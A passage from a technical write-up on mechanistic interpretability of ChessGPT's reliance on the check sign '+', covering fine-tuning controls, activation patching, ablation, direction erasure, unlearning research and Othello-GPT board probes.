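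Fine-tuning without "x" then badly damaged the model. After 1,000 games its legality was about 44% with or without "x", and after 10,000 games it was 49% with "x" and 45% without. The gap had shrunk from 9.5 points to about 4 because the model had become bad at both tasks, so none of these experiments should be judged by the gap alone. Yusuf suggests that "x" matters more than "+" to the structure of a move because it comes in the middle ("Nxe5") rather than at the end, and concedes that the fine-tuning set-up may have been unsuitable. The first suggestion is plausible, since without "x" the model must predict the destination square straight after the piece letter, which changes how it writes every capture. But it is odd that the model recovered so little with ten times as much data.

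### Controls that the post does not report

Fine-tuning on 10,000 unaltered games would show the effect of further training alone. If legality on unmarked checks stayed near 57.6%, the improvement would be due to removing the check signs. If legality on ordinary positions collapsed, the broken models would be due to the set-up, although a fault common to all the runs is less likely because the run without "+" succeeded.

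The team also doesn't report adding false check signs only at test time. This is the most direct test for a token-triggered circuit. If the model has one, a false "+" in a quiet position should shift it towards king moves. Running the test on both models would show whether the response to the sign survived fine-tuning. Training on false signs cannot show this because it changes the mechanism.

A separate score for discovered checks would test whether the fine-tuned model has learned a new shortcut based on the last move, such as treating any queen move that lands near the king as a check. In a discovered check, the piece that moves uncovers an attack by another piece behind it, so the last move does not include the attacker's name or square. Such a shortcut would do badly on these checks, but they are rare enough that the model could fail on most of them and still reach 92.2% overall.

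Scores on positions where the king is not in check would also be useful. A model that has learned to treat every position as a possible check would respond legally to more unmarked checks, but it might also move its king too often in ordinary play.

### Whether fine-tuning removed the response to the sign

The fine-tuned model still scores 5.7 points higher on text with the check sign than on text without it. A model that no longer responded to the sign would score the same on both. The gap therefore suggests that one mechanism did not replace the other, although Yusuf's account can give the impression that it did.

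There is little reason to expect this training to remove the model's response to the "+" sign. The loss scores the model's predictions from the preceding text, which never contains a "+" in the stripped games. Fine-tuning therefore discourages the model from writing the sign but never penalises what it does after reading one. Whatever part of the model reads the sign could change only as a side effect of other adjustments.

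In experiments on simpler models, fine-tuning has often left old mechanisms in place. In an early example, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained a transformer to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a", and then fine-tuned it to count "b". When every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more b than a's, a model that had rarely counted b's before kept counting a's and added one. Jain and colleagues call such an addition to an existing ability a *wrapper*. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, they could restore the ability to count a's by removing 5 to 15 neurons, and probes could often still read the number of a's from the model's activations. Higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation.

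Jain and colleagues also found that when pretraining had already given a model an ability suited to the new task, fine-tuning amplified it. ChessGPT already had such an ability, which it uses to predict the "+". Retraining may have improved the model by connecting this ability to the reply, which would be the kind of small change that Jain and colleagues usually observed.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how long an unused mechanism lasts. The researchers trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into one of several interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols, over four levels. They then fine-tuned the models on text that left out half of the expansion rules. The share of omitted rules in the models' output soon fell from one half to almost zero. Yet when an omitted rule appeared in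 the input, the models still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

ChessGPT's 97.9% on marked checks resembles the early phase of this process. The stripped games contain no signs to imitate, but the model can still use one that appears in its input. Luo and colleagues trace the later loss to random noise in the training updates, which slowly moves the parameters away from their old values. When they tripled the learning rate, the output changed in about a third of the time and the representation was lost in about a ninth, as expected if a steady push causes the change in output and accumulated noise causes the loss. If ChessGPT behaves similarly, much longer fine-tuning on stripped games would eventually erode its response to "+". The comparison is imperfect because stripping the signs also introduces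 something new, a checking move followed by a space, whereas the restricted grammar only removed rules.

Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in an 8-layer model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before training step 100, and its representation of French deteriorated only after that. One pass through 10,000 chess games would take 78 steps with batches of 128 sequences, the size used for the grammar. Step counts are not directly comparable between models, but the ARBOx3 run was short by the standards of this research.

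Research on *machine unlearning*, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, supports the same conclusion. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress information, which can still be recovered from intermediate layers. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) partly restored a suppressed output in a small network by resetting a single bias (a constant added to a unit's input) to its earlier value, but cautions that large language models may not behave the same way.

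Fine-tuning can still require a new mechanism in some cases. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) constructed one in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and a shortcut value that always reveals the label. It also has two numbers whose product matches the label in most examples and contradicts it in a small share ε of them. The numbers are scaled so that the product carries no signal overall. They proved that a simple network trained on all the data relies on the shortcut and never learns the product. A network trained from scratch without the contradicting examples learns the product, and its use of the shortcut becomes negligible.

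A network that starts with the shortcut has trouble reaching the right balance. When Dolgova and colleagues gave the unwanted examples random labels and fine-tuned on the rest, the shortcut stayed dominant. With ε at 1%, it was about 50 times as strong as the product by their measure. Training the network to do badly on the unwanted examples eventually produced the right balance, but could take almost as long as training from scratch.

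ChessGPT's original training did reward detecting attacks from the moves, because the model had to predict where each "+" belongs. If it had not, Yusuf's interpretation would be correct, and one would expect the improvement to be slow. The improvement was fast, which also fits a model that already had the detector.

### Relearning speed as a test

Researchers can test whether a mechanism survived fine-tuning by training the model on the original kind of data again and measuring how quickly the old behaviour returns. Jain and colleagues call this reverse fine-tuning. If the behaviour returns much faster than a model without the original training can learn it, the fine-tuned model probably still had most of the mechanism.

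The comparison model is essential. Jain and colleagues used one in an experiment on small models that write children's stories. They trained models to write stories with certain features, including plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. After fine-tuning, one model still put twists in 12% of its stories. When they trained it to write twists again, the share rose to 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300. A control model that had never seen twists in its original training also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, but the first model's faster early progress is good evidence that its ability to write twists had survived the fine-tuning.

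Luo and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their grammar. They took models from different points in fine-tuning, trained them on the full grammar again and counted the steps until the deleted rules reappeared at nearly the old rate. Models that had been fine-tuned for longer took more steps to relearn the rules, and this slowdown began while probes could still read the representations almost perfectly. Slow relearning may therefore mean only that the model has to undo a strong suppression.

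The network relearned rules at the three higher levels faster than a new network could learn them, as long as their representations were intact. It relearned the lowest-level rules, which link neighbouring tokens, more slowly than a new network learned them, because a new network needs very few steps to learn such rules and has no suppression to undo. These results come from a single training run, but they matter for ChessGPT because the link between "+" and a king move is also a simple association between nearby characters. For this kind of rule, the speed of relearning is poor evidence of whether the mechanism survived.

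The choice of retraining data matters too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared two kinds of harmless text for restoring unlearned information in language models. In one case, text on the same topic restored nothing even after many training steps, while text with a similar sentence structure restored the information after a few. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes models whose mathematical ability returned after brief training on chat replies unrelated to mathematics. A model's failure to recover on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it would fail on others. Failure to recover without training is also inconclusive. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), reducing the numerical precision of a model's parameters did not restore forgotten knowledge, but training did.

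For ChessGPT, the test would be to train the fine-tuned model on ordinary PGN and measure how quickly the 41.7-point gap reopens. The right comparison is a chess model trained only on games without check signs and then on the same PGN. Adding false check signs at test time would take less compute and be easier to interpret, because the fine-tuned model may still respond to "+".

### Preventing the dependence during training

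It may be easier to keep a model from depending on a sign than to train the dependence away. The simplest method is to train the model on a notation without the sign. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on games in UCI notation, which gives only a move's start and end squares. They chose this notation because a researcher can end the text with a start square and see where the model would move the piece on it. UCI notation leaves out check signs, capture signs and piece names, so the model has to work all of these out from earlier moves.

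The researchers also tested a way to give a model extra information during training without making the model depend on it. They put a letter for the piece type before randomly chosen moves in training and left the letters out at test time. Labeling 15% or 25% of moves worked best, depending on the amount of data. A comparison model received the letters before every move in both training and testing. The table shows how often each model predicted a legal end square when given the start square of the next move in the game.

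| Training games | No labels | Random labels, in training only | Labels always, also in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

Random labels helped a lot with little data but hardly at all with 200,000 games. In a harder test, the researchers supplied the square of some other piece that could legally move. Random labels raised the share of legal moves on this test from 65.5% to 80.4% with the smallest training set and from 91.9% to 93.1% with the largest.

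The closest parallel to ChessGPT is the model trained with a label before every move and tested without any. Its predictions were so poor that Toshniwal and colleagues left it off their graph. Models came to depend on the label when it was always present in training, but not when it appeared at random.

The model trained on 200,000 games without labels was still weak at answering checks. After setting aside other kinds of error, Toshniwal and colleagues had 53 test positions with the king in check. When they supplied the piece that actually moved, the model left its king under attack in 8 of the 53, or 15%. Outside check, it exposed its king in only 4 of 936 positions. On the harder test, it failed in 18 of 53 positions with a check. The samples are small, and ChessGPT trained on 80 times as many games, but the results suggest that removing the check sign is not enough to make a model handle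 checks well. Removing it also takes away a useful training task, since the model no longer has to predict where a "+" belongs.

If the training text marked a random 15% of checks, the model would still have to work out from the moves whether the king was in check. The share of unmarked checks, ε, would be 0.85, so a model that put the probability of a check at 95% from the moves would still put it at 94% after reading a move with no sign. It would also have to detect checks to predict the signs that do appear. The results with piece labels give only partial support for this approach. With 200,000 games, random labels cut the number of moves that left the king under attack from 49 to 36 on the harder test, but only from 12 to 11 when the researchers supplied the piece that actually moved.

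## Tracing and disabling a circuit that reads one token

No published work appears to locate the circuit in ChessGPT that responds to "+". Researchers have traced similar components in other models, and their methods should work on ChessGPT, which is small, with 64 attention heads and an alphabet of 32 characters. So far, those methods yield only predictions about ChessGPT.

### Neurons that respond to one token

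*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron that seems to activate if and only if the previous token contains a comma. A "+" detector of the same type would activate on the space after "Qh4+". Neurons that respond to the current token are more common and are mostly in the first two layers of GPT-2. Neurons that respond to the previous token are mostly in layers 4 to 6. Many of these neurons have near-duplicates that respond to the same token, so removing one may not remove the response.

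Activations are the easiest evidence to collect for such a claim. The GPT-2 study gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as "the previous token contains a comma", and computes how much of a neuron's variance the label explains:

1 − [(1 − β)σ²(v | y = 0) + βσ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is the label and β is the share of tokens with the label. A value of 1 means that the label accounts for all the variation. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) use a stricter test in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. A neuron counts as a token detector if it activates at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens is present and those tokens account for at least 95% of its activations. They found 5,351 such neurons in OPT-66b, a language model with 66 billion parameters. Many of the 30 check features in ChessGPT would probably fail a similar test for check, because they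 miss many checks.

Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the matrix that produces the logits gives an idea of which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely when it is active. When Voita and colleagues did this, more than 80% of the token detectors made the tokens that activated them less likely. They interpret this as a way of clearing the current token from the residual stream to make room for the prediction of the next one. So a ChessGPT neuron that detects "+" perfectly might only erase that sign and play no part in choosing the reply.

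Weights can also make a neuron look idle when it isn't. One last-layer neuron in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* has almost no direct effect on any logit, but it changes the scale of the whole residual stream and so makes the model less confident. The evidence comes from fixing the neuron's activation at higher values and comparing the effect with that of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. In another test, the researchers removed one neuron's contribution from the input of a single attention head, leaving the neuron's other effects intact. The head then attended less to the start of the text and produced a larger output. The claim about the comma neuron rests mainly on its activations, so it is weaker as a claim about function.

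*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studies whole circuits, describes many of their neurons in terms of one or a few tokens, and scores each neuron's effect.

### Three routes from the check to the reply

In `Qh4+ 3.`, ChessGPT chooses White's reply at the full stop. The fact that White is in check could get there in three ways.

- Through the "+": an attention head at the full stop reads from the position of the sign.
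- Through the last character of the move: the head reads from the "4", where the network has already detected the attack in order to predict the "+".
- Through the board: the network detects the attack afresh at the full stop, from what it has stored about the pieces.

A head's attention to the "+" does not prove that the network uses the sign. Heads in each layer can add information from the preceding "4" to the "+" position, so by the middle layers that position may hold both the symbol and the result of the network's own computation. The space and the move number can also relay information from the "+" to the full stop, so the full stop may never read from the "+" directly.

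However the model detects that it is in check, it needs the board state to choose a reply. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* describes a ChessGPT feature that marks moves resolving a diagonal check by creating a pin. An intervention that disables only the response to the check sign should leave features like this one working.

### Matched pairs of game strings

Activation patching compares two texts that should differ in only one respect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two ways of making the second text: adding random noise to the encoding of the crucial tokens, or replacing them with other tokens. With replacement, both texts can be ordinary inputs. One experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal lengths and different answers. A "+" with noise added would not match any of ChessGPT's 32 characters, so replacement is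 the better choice here too.

Deleting the sign, as the earlier experiments did, misaligns the two strings, so they can't be used as a pair for patching. Every later character moves one place towards the start, and the full stop in one string lines up with the move number in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) ran into the same problem with edits that change the number of tokens, and restricted its patching to replacements that preserve the length. A shift can also affect neurons that respond to position, such as those Voita and colleagues found, which activate only within certain ranges of positions regardless of the text. Full stops appeared at nearly every position in ChessGPT's training data, so moving one by a single character probably does little harm to its play, and the alignment matters mainly for patching.

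The simplest remedy is to replace the "+" with a second space, which keeps the length but produces a double space that PGN never contains. A researcher would also need to test the double space in quiet positions to find out how much damage it does by itself. Another option is to delete the "+" and add a semicolon at the start of the game. Everything after the deleted "+" then keeps its original position in the text, but the moves before it shift by one character.

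Changing the position while keeping the text almost the same is easier than it sounds. In `;1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4`, the queen gives check. In `;1.e4 e5 2.d4 Qh4`, it does not, because White's pawn still stands on f2 and blocks the diagonal. The strings have equal lengths and differ in one character. Combined with the two versions of the sign, they give four texts:

| | "+" after Qh4 | Second space instead |
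|---|---|---|
| 2.f4, check | Correct record | Check without its sign |
| 2.d4, no check | False sign | Neither check nor sign |

Texts in the same row or column differ by one character. Testing one opening is not enough, since ChessGPT may have memorized the moves people usually play there. A chess program could find more pairs by searching game records for an earlier move where changing one character gives another legal move, keeps the later moves legal, and removes the check.

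### Patching by position and layer

The experimenter runs the model on both texts of a pair, stores the residual stream at every position and layer, and then copies one stored vector at a time into the other run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. *Denoising* copies from the intact text into the altered one and identifies activations that are sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* copies in the opposite direction and identifies activations that are necessary to maintain it. The results can be very different. If ChessGPT has two working routes, noising alone could miss both, because corrupting one may change nothing while the other still works. With denoising, restoring either route may be enough to bring back a legal reply.

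A common way to score a patch is

R = (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_intact − m_altered),

where m is some measure of the behaviour. R is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the behaviour fully. After Qh4+, m could be the logit for "K" minus the logit for "N", which would begin the illegal Nf3. The final score should use complete moves, because a first character can be ambiguous. After "g", the model could continue with g3, which blocks the check, or with g4, which doesn't.

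The best place to start tracing is the token before the "+". Both `2.f4 Qh4` and `2.d4 Qh4` are correct PGN up to the final "4", but the first should continue with "+" and the second with a space. In the lowest layers, the two runs differ only at the changed letter. At some higher layer, copying the vector at the final "4" from the first run into the second should be enough to make the model predict "+" there. By that layer, the network has finished detecting the check at the "4". If the layer is very late, that would explain why ChessGPT can mark checks it fails to respond to.

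For the reply itself, each route predicts a different pattern:

| Route | Same moves: copy the "+" position into the text without a sign | Neither text has a sign: copy the last "4" from the check game into the quiet game |
|---|---|---|
| Through the "+" | Restores replies to check, starting from the lowest layer | No effect |
| Through the "4" | Little effect | Shift towards replies to check, only after the network has detected the check and before the full stop reads it |
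| Through the board | Little effect | Little effect |

If the network detects the check afresh at the full stop, the changed letter in White's second move should matter in the low layers and the full stop in the high ones, with no layers in between where the "4" is enough. The board information may also be spread over many characters, in which case copying any one of them could have very little effect. A mixture of routes would produce intermediate scores.

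Another test separates the effect of the "+" from the effect of any other information at its token position. The experimenter copies the vector at a false "+" into a game with an unmarked check. If this restores legal replies as well as the vector from a true check does, the response depends on the "+" itself. If only the vector from a true check works, that vector also contains a result that the network computed from the moves.

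Patching could also show whether the space after an unmarked check overrides the model's own detection of the check. The experimenter would delete the check sign, as Kutasov and Steinberg did, then block later positions from attending to the space after the move. If the model then answered most unmarked checks legally, it must have detected them all along. If its answers didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the "4" might never have been on the route.

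*Spontaneous Context Restoration* follows the information up through the layers with little compute. At each layer tested, it patches all the positions where the texts differ, then separately all the positions where they agree. When the sign is the only difference, patching its position should have the whole effect until the layer where other positions read the sign, and the effect then moves to those positions. Even a complete sweep of the example's 21 characters and 8 layers takes only 168 patches per pair and direction.

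### From positions to heads and neurons

Once patching has narrowed the search to a few layers and positions, the experimenter can patch individual heads and neurons. Attention patterns suggest where to begin. Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, sorted the attention heads of the 12-layer chess model by Toshniwal and colleagues by what they attend to. They averaged each of its 144 heads over the first 20 tokens of 1,000 games and found four frequent patterns:

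| Pattern | What the head attends to | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Big checkers | Earlier moves of one of the two players | 20 |
| Columns | Earlier start squares or earlier end squares | 7 |
| Window pane | For example, White's earlier end squares when choosing White's end square, and all positions about equally at other times | 7 |
| Checkers | Earlier start squares when choosing a start square, earlier end squares when choosing an end square | 3 |

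None of the four patterns appears in layers 8, 11 or 12. The paper calls three heads in the last layer "amorphous" because their attention is diffuse and probably depends on the state of the game. A response to "+" would more likely resemble a regular pattern, since the sign has a fixed place in the notation. The taxonomy doesn't include such a response because the model reads UCI moves, which contain no check sign. The averaging method would also need changes for ChessGPT. Every UCI move in the paper's data takes exactly two tokens, but PGN moves vary in length, so the tenth character might be a piece in one game and a space in another. Heads would have to be compared by role, such as the attention from each full stop to the last character of the preceding move.

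Davis and Sukthankar did not ablate the heads, so the attention patterns show where the heads attend, but not whether the output depends on that attention. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) illustrates the difference with two heads from the same layer of a transformer for tabular data. Their attention was equally concentrated, but only one had a large effect when ablated.

A head's weights show what it could pass on from the "+" sign. If a head at the full stop gives the "+" position an attention weight A, it adds A·W_O W_V x₊ to the stream, where x₊ is the normalised stream at the "+" and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The experimenter can compare this vector with the logit directions for "K" and the other characters, and with the input weights of later neurons. In the first layer, x₊ is almost entirely the encoding of "+", so a table for 8 heads and 32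 characters needs only 256 entries.

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) did a larger calculation of this kind on GPT-2 Small. He combined six first-layer heads that spread their attention widely and estimated how much each vocabulary token would add to each neuron's input. This required only the weights and one sample text to set the scale of the attention. One neuron he found separates Commonwealth from American English, with "favour" and "Labour" pushing its input in one direction and "color" and "Center" in the other. A ChessGPT neuron with a large input from "+" may similarly be adding up input from many characters, so responding to "+" may not be its main function.

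### Ablating the suspects

The heads and neurons that survive these tests are candidates for ablation. If they only read the sign, removing them should have a specific set of effects:

| Test | Expected result after ablation |
|---|---|
| Checks marked with "+" | Fewer legal replies |
| Checks without "+" | Little change from about 60% |
| Quiet positions with a false "+" | Less of a shift towards king moves |
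| Ordinary positions | No change |
| Predicting the "+" | Still correct in about 97% of cases |

A fall in legal replies to check is weak evidence by itself, because damaging almost any important part of the network could cause it. Repeating the ablation on the fine-tuned model would show whether its remaining advantage on marked checks comes from the same components.

An independent project on Maia-3, a model that predicts human chess moves, shows why the controls matter. Maia-3 receives the board directly, with one token for each of the 64 squares, so the project is not evidence about whether models track a position from text. The project examined how the smallest version, with 5 million parameters, finds knight forks of the king and queen. Ablating one head in the sixth of its eight layers changed the model's top move in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head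 in the layer. It also lowered the fork's logit by 2.78 on average, while ablating any other head in the layer changed the logit by at most 0.14.

These comparisons rule out the possibility that ablating any head in the layer would do similar damage, and they made it look as though the author had found a fork detector. *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* then tested the same head on other kinds of moves. When a pawn rather than a knight made the fork, ablation changed the logit by only +0.10. The head also affected knight moves that forked nothing:

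| Knight move | Change in logit after ablation |
|---|---|
| Good, with a new threat | −0.67 |
| Good, no new attack | −0.30 |
| Bad, with a new threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, no new attack | +0.78 |

A positive number means the head normally suppresses the move. The author withdrew the fork interpretation and now describes the head as grading knight moves, suppressing pointless ones especially strongly. All the original test positions involved a knight move, so they could not distinguish the effect of forks from the effect of knight moves in general.

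The search in ChessGPT could easily go wrong in the same way. An experimenter who measures the response to check by the logit for "K" may find a head that promotes king moves in general, even when there is no check, as in many endgame positions. The controls should therefore include king moves outside check, and checks that White has to answer by blocking or capturing. A head that responds to the check sign should affect all replies to check but have little effect on king moves when there is no check.

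### How other components hide the effect

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the first time. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), researchers used attention to pick the five clearest induction heads in each model, then ablated them by replacing their outputs with average values. This removed between 3.6% (in GPT-2 Large) and 63.7% of the models' improvement on repeated text. In GPT-2 Large, other heads must have been able to produce nearly all of the improvement.

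Removing a larger group solves this problem but makes the group hard to interpret. In Pythia-2.8B, the researchers found a community of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and ablating it removed 97.1% of the improvement. Ablating an equally large set of other heads removed only 2.9%, so the number of heads alone can't explain the damage. But the community was so large that they couldn't match its number of heads in each layer without reusing many of its heads in the control. ChessGPT has only 8 heads per layer, so it will also quickly run out of heads for matched controls.

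A later component can compensate for a head by always cancelling a fixed share of its output, rather than by switching on when the head is ablated. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit for "K" after a check sign, and a later component always cancels 40% of that. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by only 3, although the head contributes 5. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation in general works this way, with a fixed coefficient that is present before anyone intervenes. The researchers tested the idea on four instruction-tuned models and on a known circuit in GPT-2 Small.

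*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests there may be more than one mechanism. The researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one after another, from a model with 410 million parameters. Other heads that had been suppressing the retrieved answer almost stopped doing so, and backup heads contributed more. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the backup heads hardly responded. The fading suppression fits a fixed coefficient well, but the backup response is harder to classify because it seems to depend on more than the direct input.

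In ChessGPT, ablating a component may therefore have little effect because the component is unimportant, because a second route takes over, or because another component stops counteracting it. Measuring what each later component adds to the logit before and after the ablation helps distinguish these cases, as does cutting one connection at a time. Near-duplicate neurons need to be ablated together, since removing only one may have no effect.

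The result also depends on what replaces the component's output. *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average, and *resample ablation* sets it to the value it had on another text. If zero is far outside the component's normal range, later layers receive an input they never had in training, and the model can fail for that reason alone. For some heads, zero is close to a normal output. GPT-2's heads often attend entirely to the start of the text when they have nothing to contribute. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that when this happens in GPT-2 Medium, the median head's output is about 19 times smaller than usual.

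Mean ablation can also give the rest of the network a false cue about check. If the side to move is in check at about 7% of full stops, as the Lichess figures suggest, a sign-reading head's average output there is very close to its output when there is no sign. Replacing the head's output with that average therefore signals that the king is not in check, which is the same false cue that complicates the deletion test. An average over equal numbers of marked checks and quiet positions would be more neutral, though the head might never produce such an output. Using several replacement values and reporting all the results is safer than relying on one.

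### Erasing a direction and editing features

An experimenter who can't find a small set of components can try to remove the information instead. If a unit vector v separates texts with the sign from texts without it, *direction erasure* replaces the residual stream x with

x′ = x − ((x − x̄)·v)v,

where x̄ is an average stream. Every input then has the same value along v, and the rest of the stream stays the same. The vector could come from a probe or from the average difference between matched pairs.

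With erasure, it doesn't matter how many neurons write the information, but erasure may remove too much. If the network stores "the text contains a check sign" and "the queen attacks the king" along the same direction at the full stop, erasing that direction there disables all three routes at once. The experimenter would do better to erase it at the position of the "+", or only from the output of the heads that read the "+". A probe's direction may also merely correlate with the sign, in which case erasing it changes nothing.

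Editing along a direction can still be precise. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, 2026) trained a 12-layer chess model on UCI moves and tried to make it predict moves as if a piece were missing. They subtracted a probe's direction for the piece the model was about to move, then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that were legal without that piece.

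| Edit | Probability on moves legal without the piece |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Linear probe direction | 88.8% |
| Directions from SAEs | Barely above 41% |

The SAE edits had almost no useful effect. The abstract describes this last result as a 41% success rate, which is misleading because the unedited model scores the same. The probe edit left the model's top choice unchanged in only 0.05% of cases, compared with 98.75% for a random vector of the same length, so the direction of the edit matters far more than its size. Davis and colleagues also tried adding the model's own activations from six tokens later, and the probability on legal moves fell to 55% for the original board and 62% for the later one. This shows that adding a vector can disrupt the model's predictions even when the vector comes from the model itself. It isn't evidence against activation patching, which replaces a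 vector rather than adding to it.

These results favour linear directions over SAE features for removing the response to "+", but they concern pieces on squares. SAEs may do better with a symbol that is either present or absent. Kutasov and Steinberg did change ChessGPT's output by setting the values of SAE features directly, whereas Davis and colleagues turned their SAEs' information into a single direction to subtract.

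Some edits can be made permanent by changing the model's weights. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen changed how well ChessGPT plays by adding a skill vector to the residual stream, and noted that adding the vector to a layer's bias has the same effect without extra computation when the model runs. A bias can't remove the response to "+", because it shifts every position equally, whether or not there is a "+". Changing a head's output matrix from W_O to (I − vvᵀ)W_O would work better, because the head could no longer write along v, but this has the same risks as zero ablation.

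An easier experiment would be to set the 30 check features to zero while leaving the "+" in the text, then measure how many complete replies remain legal. Kutasov and Steinberg turned the features down and measured the logit for "K", but they did not measure the legality of complete replies. Doing so would show how much of the drop to about 60% legal replies the features account for. If far more than 60% of replies stayed legal, either the sign must also act through something the features miss, or the false cue from the missing sign must cause some of the drop.

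## Reading and editing the board inside chess and Othello models

A transformer can compute a position from a list of moves and use it to choose the next move. The best evidence comes from Othello, a board game whose records contain nothing like chess's check sign. Researchers read the board from a model's activations, changed one square there, and found that the model's moves fit the edited board although the text stayed the same. A fixed response to symbols in the text could not produce that result, so any account of a model's behaviour based only on symbols has to explain it.

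### Othello and Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs flip to that colour. A player who can't trap anything passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

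A record of an Othello game is a list of squares. It doesn't show which discs flipped, and one move can flip discs in several directions, so working out who owns a square means combining many earlier moves. Working out whether a square is occupied is much easier, because a square outside the centre is occupied if and only if it has appeared in the record.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The model, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers of 8 heads and a 512-dimensional residual stream, the same as ChessGPT. Its top choice was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was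 still only 0.02%.

### Reading the squares

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but nonlinear probes with one hidden layer did well. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got better results from linear probes on the same model by labelling each square as "mine" (the colour of the player to move), "yours" or empty.

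| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, untrained network | Lowest error, Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | Black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | Black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | Mine, yours, empty | 63.0% | 0.4% |

The first linear probes apparently learned little about colour, since knowing which squares are occupied can explain most of their score with the old labels. About 47% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would get about 27% of all squares wrong.

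The new labels work because the model predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both. A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" one move later. If the network stores ownership relative to the player to move, the code for "black" reverses every turn, so no single linear direction can represent it consistently. A nonlinear probe can still recover the color by combining ownership with whose turn it is. Nanda's earlier blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, speculates that Li's nonlinear probes did this, which would mean the probes were doing part of the computation.

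The untrained network's 63% error rate is a poor baseline, since always answering "empty" would be wrong on only about 53% of squares. The untrained networks that Li and colleagues used give a more useful comparison. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) also found the main result in an 8-layer model they trained themselves. The new labels raised their linear probes' accuracy from about 76% to 99.5%.

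### Changing a square

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the board, but not that the model uses it. Editing the activations tests this. With a linear probe, the test has four steps:

1. Run the model on an unfinished game and choose a square to change, such as an opponent's disc that should become "mine".
2. Take the direction p that the probe associates with the new content of that square.
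3. Add a multiple of it to the residual stream, x′ = x + αp, and let the model finish its computation.
4. Use an Othello program to find the N moves that would be legal on the edited board, and compare them with the model's N highest-ranked moves.

The error is the number of illegal moves in the model's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Both lists have N moves, so every wrong move also displaces a right one and adds 2 to the error. Nanda and colleagues report these averages over 1,000 test cases:

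| Edit | No intervention | Li's nonlinear method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.10 means the model's list contained a wrong move in at most 5% of cases. Without an intervention, the list contained more than one wrong move on average, because it still matched the original board.

Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe has no single direction to add to the activations, so they used gradient descent to adjust the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the desired board. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards because later layers partly restored the original board. Such a powerful method could push the activations into a state that the network never normally enters, but edits made by simple addition also work, which makes this less of a worry.

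Li and colleagues also edited 1,000 positions into boards that no legal game can reach. The average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model cannot have learned its answers from records of games that ended in these boards, so it must apply what it has learned about legal moves to the altered representation.

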